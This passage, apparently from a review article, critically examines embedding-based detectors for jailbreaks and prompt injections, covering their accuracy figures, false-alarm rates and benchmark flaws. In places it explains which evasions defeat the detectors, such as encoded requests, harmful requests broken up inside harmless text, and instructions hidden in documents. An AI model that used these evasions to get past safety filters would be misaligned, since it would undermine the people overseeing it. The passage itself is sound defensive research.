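(The paper gives two different values for JailbreakBench.) The detection rate depends far more on the collection than on the language. Safe Guard consists mainly of attacks that follow familiar templates, and most of them stay close to the library even after translation. Aegis covers many kinds of unsafe content, and the detector misses nearly all of it. In the earlier example of 10,000 texts, 100 of them attacks, a 1% false-alarm rate means 99 false alarms. The detector would catch about 92 of the attacks if they resembled those in Safe Guard, and about 3 if they resembled those in Aegis.

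The detector did surprisingly poorly on Prompt Injection Safety, the collection that supplied the library, because the safe prompts there also score high. It flagged 28.4% of that collection's safe English prompts at a threshold of 0.725, but only 0.4% of those in Safe Guard at a lower threshold of 0.60. A likely reason is that safe and unsafe prompts from one source share topics and phrasing, which raise cosine similarity whether or not a request is harmful.

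Enlarging the library can make this worse. Because the score is a maximum, adding an attack can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. When Alanova and colleagues used the whole library instead of a quarter of it, the share of unsafe English prompts caught in Prompt Injection Safety rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 63.2% to 80.1%. They recommend adding missed attacks to the library over time. A developer who does this should also keep resetting the threshold.

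The researchers propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages and claim that it keeps false alarms low in most settings. Their results for Prompt Injection Safety contradict this, because a threshold of 0.725 flags 28.4% of safe English prompts and a lower one would flag at least as many.

The same problem affects their strongest result. They placed the filter in front of three language models and counted successful jailbreaks, which fell by an average of 96.2% on Prompt Injection Safety. A threshold that catches a quarter of attacks could hardly produce such a large drop. Their figures imply that only 8 of 500 unsafe prompts passed the filter for one model and one Russian translation. Elsewhere in the paper, a setting that caught 82% of such prompts also flagged 44% of safe ones, so the filter probably blocked at least that share of safe prompts here. On the other three collections,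 successful jailbreaks fell by 50.0%, 43.7% and 18.6%.

### Prototypes of harmful and harmless prompts

Instead of storing thousands of single attacks, Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, used a few averages called prototypes, some for harmful prompts and some for harmless ones. They first fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 with a contrastive loss:

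log( 1 + Σₚ Σₙ exp( λ(*s*ₙ − *s*ₚ) ) )

Here *s*ₚ is the cosine of a pair of prompts with the same label, and *s*ₙ is the cosine of a pair with one harmful and one harmless prompt. Suppose λ is 20 and a batch has one pair of each kind. If the same-label pair has a cosine of 0.5 and the mixed pair has 0.7, the loss is about 4. If the cosines are swapped, the loss is about 0.02. Training therefore makes closeness depend on the label, so a prompt about fraud and one about weapons should end up close together because both are harmful.

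A clustering algorithm then divides the harmful prompts into 4 to 12 groups and does the same for the harmless ones. The mean of each group is a prototype. If *d*_h is a new prompt's cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype and *d*_b its distance to the nearest harmless one, its harmfulness score is

*p* = exp(−*d*_h/*T*) / ( exp(−*d*_h/*T*) + exp(−*d*_b/*T*) )

This is a softmax with temperature *T*. When *T* is 0.5, distances of 0.2 and 0.7 give a score of 0.73. The score depends only on the difference between the two distances, so a prompt equally far from both sets gets 0.5, even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

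The table compares this method's accuracy with that of a logistic regression classifier on the same fine-tuned embeddings. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, and BeaverTailsQA pairs questions with answers.

| Collection | Prototypes, original encoder | Prototypes, fine-tuned encoder | Classifier, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 79.32% | 94.13% | 94.43% |
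| WildJailbreak | 78.70% | 95.24% | 95.54% |
| BeaverTailsQA | 71.34% | 80.48% | 82.24% |

The prototype method's accuracy is within 0.30 percentage points of the classifier's on the first two collections and within 1.76 on the third. This is mostly due to fine-tuning, without which the prototypes are 9 to 17 points less accurate. Fine-tuning helped the classifier less, which makes sense because a classifier can pick up differences that have little effect on distance. The prototype method still needs labelled examples, though fewer than the classifier. On WildGuardMix, it used 15,846 and the classifier used 51,846.

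These results apply to new prompts from the collection used in training. Qiu and Li also trained on each of four collections and tested on the other three. The fourth collection, TomGibbs, is a set of conversations that includes attacks spread over several messages. Accuracy across these tests averaged 71.9% for prototypes and 70.3% for the classifier. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompt texts, and training on either one and testing on the other gave the highest accuracies, all above 90%. Without these two cases, the averages fall to 68.0% and 66.1%.

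The paper also reports that prototypes beat Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, on all four collections, but Qiu and Li had adapted only the prototypes to each collection. Across the ten transfers between collections with no known shared texts, the prototypes had a higher AUROC than Llama Guard in six and a lower one in four.

TomGibbs also tests whether alarming words make harmless text look harmful. After each user message, the prototype detector scored all the user's messages so far, and it flagged the conversation if any score passed the threshold. It missed 4% of harmful conversations and flagged none of the 168 completely harmless ones, but it flagged 45% of 160 conversations with a harmless aim and harmful or toxic vocabulary. When it scored each message separately, it flagged 75% of these conversations. So even an encoder trained to separate harmful from harmless text can react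 more to the subject of a question than to its purpose.

### Classifiers trained on embeddings

A classifier can replace distances by learning from labelled examples which combinations of embedding entries indicate harm. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on embeddings of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 ordinary prompts. The embeddings came from BGE-small, an encoder with 33 million parameters.

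The best classifier combined many small decision trees. It caught 95.9% of harmful test prompts, with an AUROC of 0.990. Logistic regression caught 94.7%. A classifier that took a vote among the five nearest training prompts caught only 86.0% but raised fewer false alarms. Learned weights therefore worked better than distance with these embeddings, at least at the thresholds tested.

The main attraction of this method is its speed. Computing the embedding took about 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, and the best classifier added about 10. The paper's abstract gives a total of 37.6 milliseconds, but that figure is for a different classifier. Other teams timed the slower safety models in the comparison on other hardware, so the size of the speed advantage is uncertain.

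Encoded text is a problem for all of these methods. If an encoding replaces the letters of a harmful request with other characters, the embedding model receives none of the words that would place the request near known attacks. Ahmed and colleagues' classifier caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts without decoding, and all 100 when a program decoded them first. Decoding has to happen before the embedding step, and it works only for encodings that the program recognises.

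The classifier also missed all 60 prompts in a test where harmful requests were broken up and placed inside harmless-looking text. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 ordinary prompts, because no ordinary prompt scored above 0.027. This contradicts their main results, in which 4.8% of the classifier's flags at a threshold of 0.25 were false alarms, so roughly 120 ordinary prompts scored above 0.25. The lower threshold would flag at least those prompts too, so its true false alarm rate is unknown.

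### Comparing a prompt with a cleaned copy

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, compare a suspect prompt with a rewritten version of itself rather than with known attacks. GPT-3.5 rewrites the prompt to keep its legitimate task and remove any manipulation. The drift score is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two versions.

The language model should hardly change an ordinary email when cleaning it, so the email's drift should be near 0. If an email contains planted instructions, the model should remove them, which should make the drift larger. The email's topic doesn't affect the comparison, because both versions are about the same thing.

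The method learns from known attacks, although it is called "zero-shot". Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on labelled pairs, training it to treat two clean texts as similar and an injected text and its clean version as dissimilar. They then tested it on 51,603 other pairs from the same dataset of emails, half of them with injections. With all-mpnet-base-v2 as the encoder, accuracy was 90.75% and the detector caught 81.8% of injections. A second table gives detection rates between 86.2% and 95.9% for the five types of injection. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every type, so the two tables must describe different settings or contain an error.

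In four of the five example pairs printed in the paper, the "clean" version still contains the instruction to send the email that the attacker wanted. The rewriting mostly removed odd formatting and false claims of authority. A detector trained on such pairs may learn to detect the formatting and miss an instruction in plain prose.

The method also needs a clean version of every incoming message. If a language model has to write it, the filter loses much of the speed that makes embeddings attractive. The right threshold depends on what share of messages are attacks. Sekar and colleagues aimed to flag about half of all pairs, which suited their test set but would not suit a system where one message in a hundred is an attack.

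### Types of jailbreak left out of training

All these methods assume that new attacks resemble old ones. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They removed one type of jailbreak prompt from the training data, trained a detector on the rest and tested it on the missing type. Their dataset had about 1,480 jailbreak prompts and 13,700 ordinary ones.

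They first compared detectors on familiar types. Some used fixed embeddings from BERT, while another fine-tuned the whole of BERT for the task. Others used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. These are averages over 30 training runs:

| Input | Classifier | AUROC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | BERT | 0.997 | 1.7% |
| TF-IDF | Extra trees | 0.986 | 4.2% |
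| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 0.954 | 15.1% |
| Fixed BERT embeddings | Logistic regression | 0.912 | 18.9% |
| Fixed BERT embeddings | Extra trees | 0.904 | 26.7% |

Fixed embeddings did worse than weighted word counts. Jailbreak prompts in this collection often mention OpenAI, ethics and guidelines, and word counts include such terms directly. The result may not hold for encoders trained to produce sentence embeddings, which did much better in Ahmed and colleagues' tests on other data.

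Only the fine-tuned BERT was tested on attack types missing from its training data. It missed 4% of role-play prompts and 8% of prompts that appeal to the model's ethics. For three types of prompt that claim special privileges or pretend that the model has no restrictions, it missed 0%, 0% and 4%. The AUROC was at least 0.99 in every test.

This is good evidence that a fine-tuned classifier can recognise some new kinds of jailbreak, but the test is easier than it sounds. The three types about privileges are closely related, so when one was removed, the other two stayed in the training data. People had labelled the type of only a few hundred prompts. A classifier with just over 80% accuracy labelled the rest, so some prompts of the removed type probably stayed in the training data under another label. The ordinary prompts came from the same source in training and testing, so only the attacks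 were new. Hawkins and colleagues did not repeat the test with fixed embeddings, so it does not show how well a library or a set of prototypes would detect new kinds of jailbreak.

### Small tests and shared sources

A perfect score can come from a small test. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, trained logistic regression on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings of 407 prompts and tested it on another 102. It classified all 102 correctly, and so did a version trained across three sites that did not share their prompts. But only 51 of the test prompts were attacks, and a detector that misses 5% of attacks would still catch all 51 about 7% of the time. Jayathilaka also attributes the perfect result to the small and controlled dataset.

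Reworded copies can make a test set look larger than it is. Ahmed and colleagues expanded 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench into 800 by rewording them, and 315 Bengali prompts into another 800. These 1,600 prompts made up most of the 2,568 harmful prompts in their test set, but they represent only 415 separate requests.

Ahmed and colleagues took the harmful test prompts from collections the classifier had not seen, which is a sound precaution, but they took all the ordinary prompts, for both training and testing, from a single collection, AlpacaEval. As in most of T3's tests, the detector may have responded to a prompt's source rather than its harmfulness. The Bengali prompts were even easier to distinguish from the ordinary prompts, because the ordinary prompts were in English.

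Pooling many collections does not remove this problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a benchmark with 105,000 prompts from 17 groups. Six of the groups contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A detector trained on prompts from those 11 groups can label new ones correctly just by recognising which group they come from.

The benchmark therefore includes tests on a whole dataset that was left out of training. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which AUROC was several points higher on ordinary random splits than on such tests, and many of the features that detectors relied on were specific to a dataset. Several commercial detectors in that research also failed on indirect attacks, where the instructions are hidden in a document that the language model reads.
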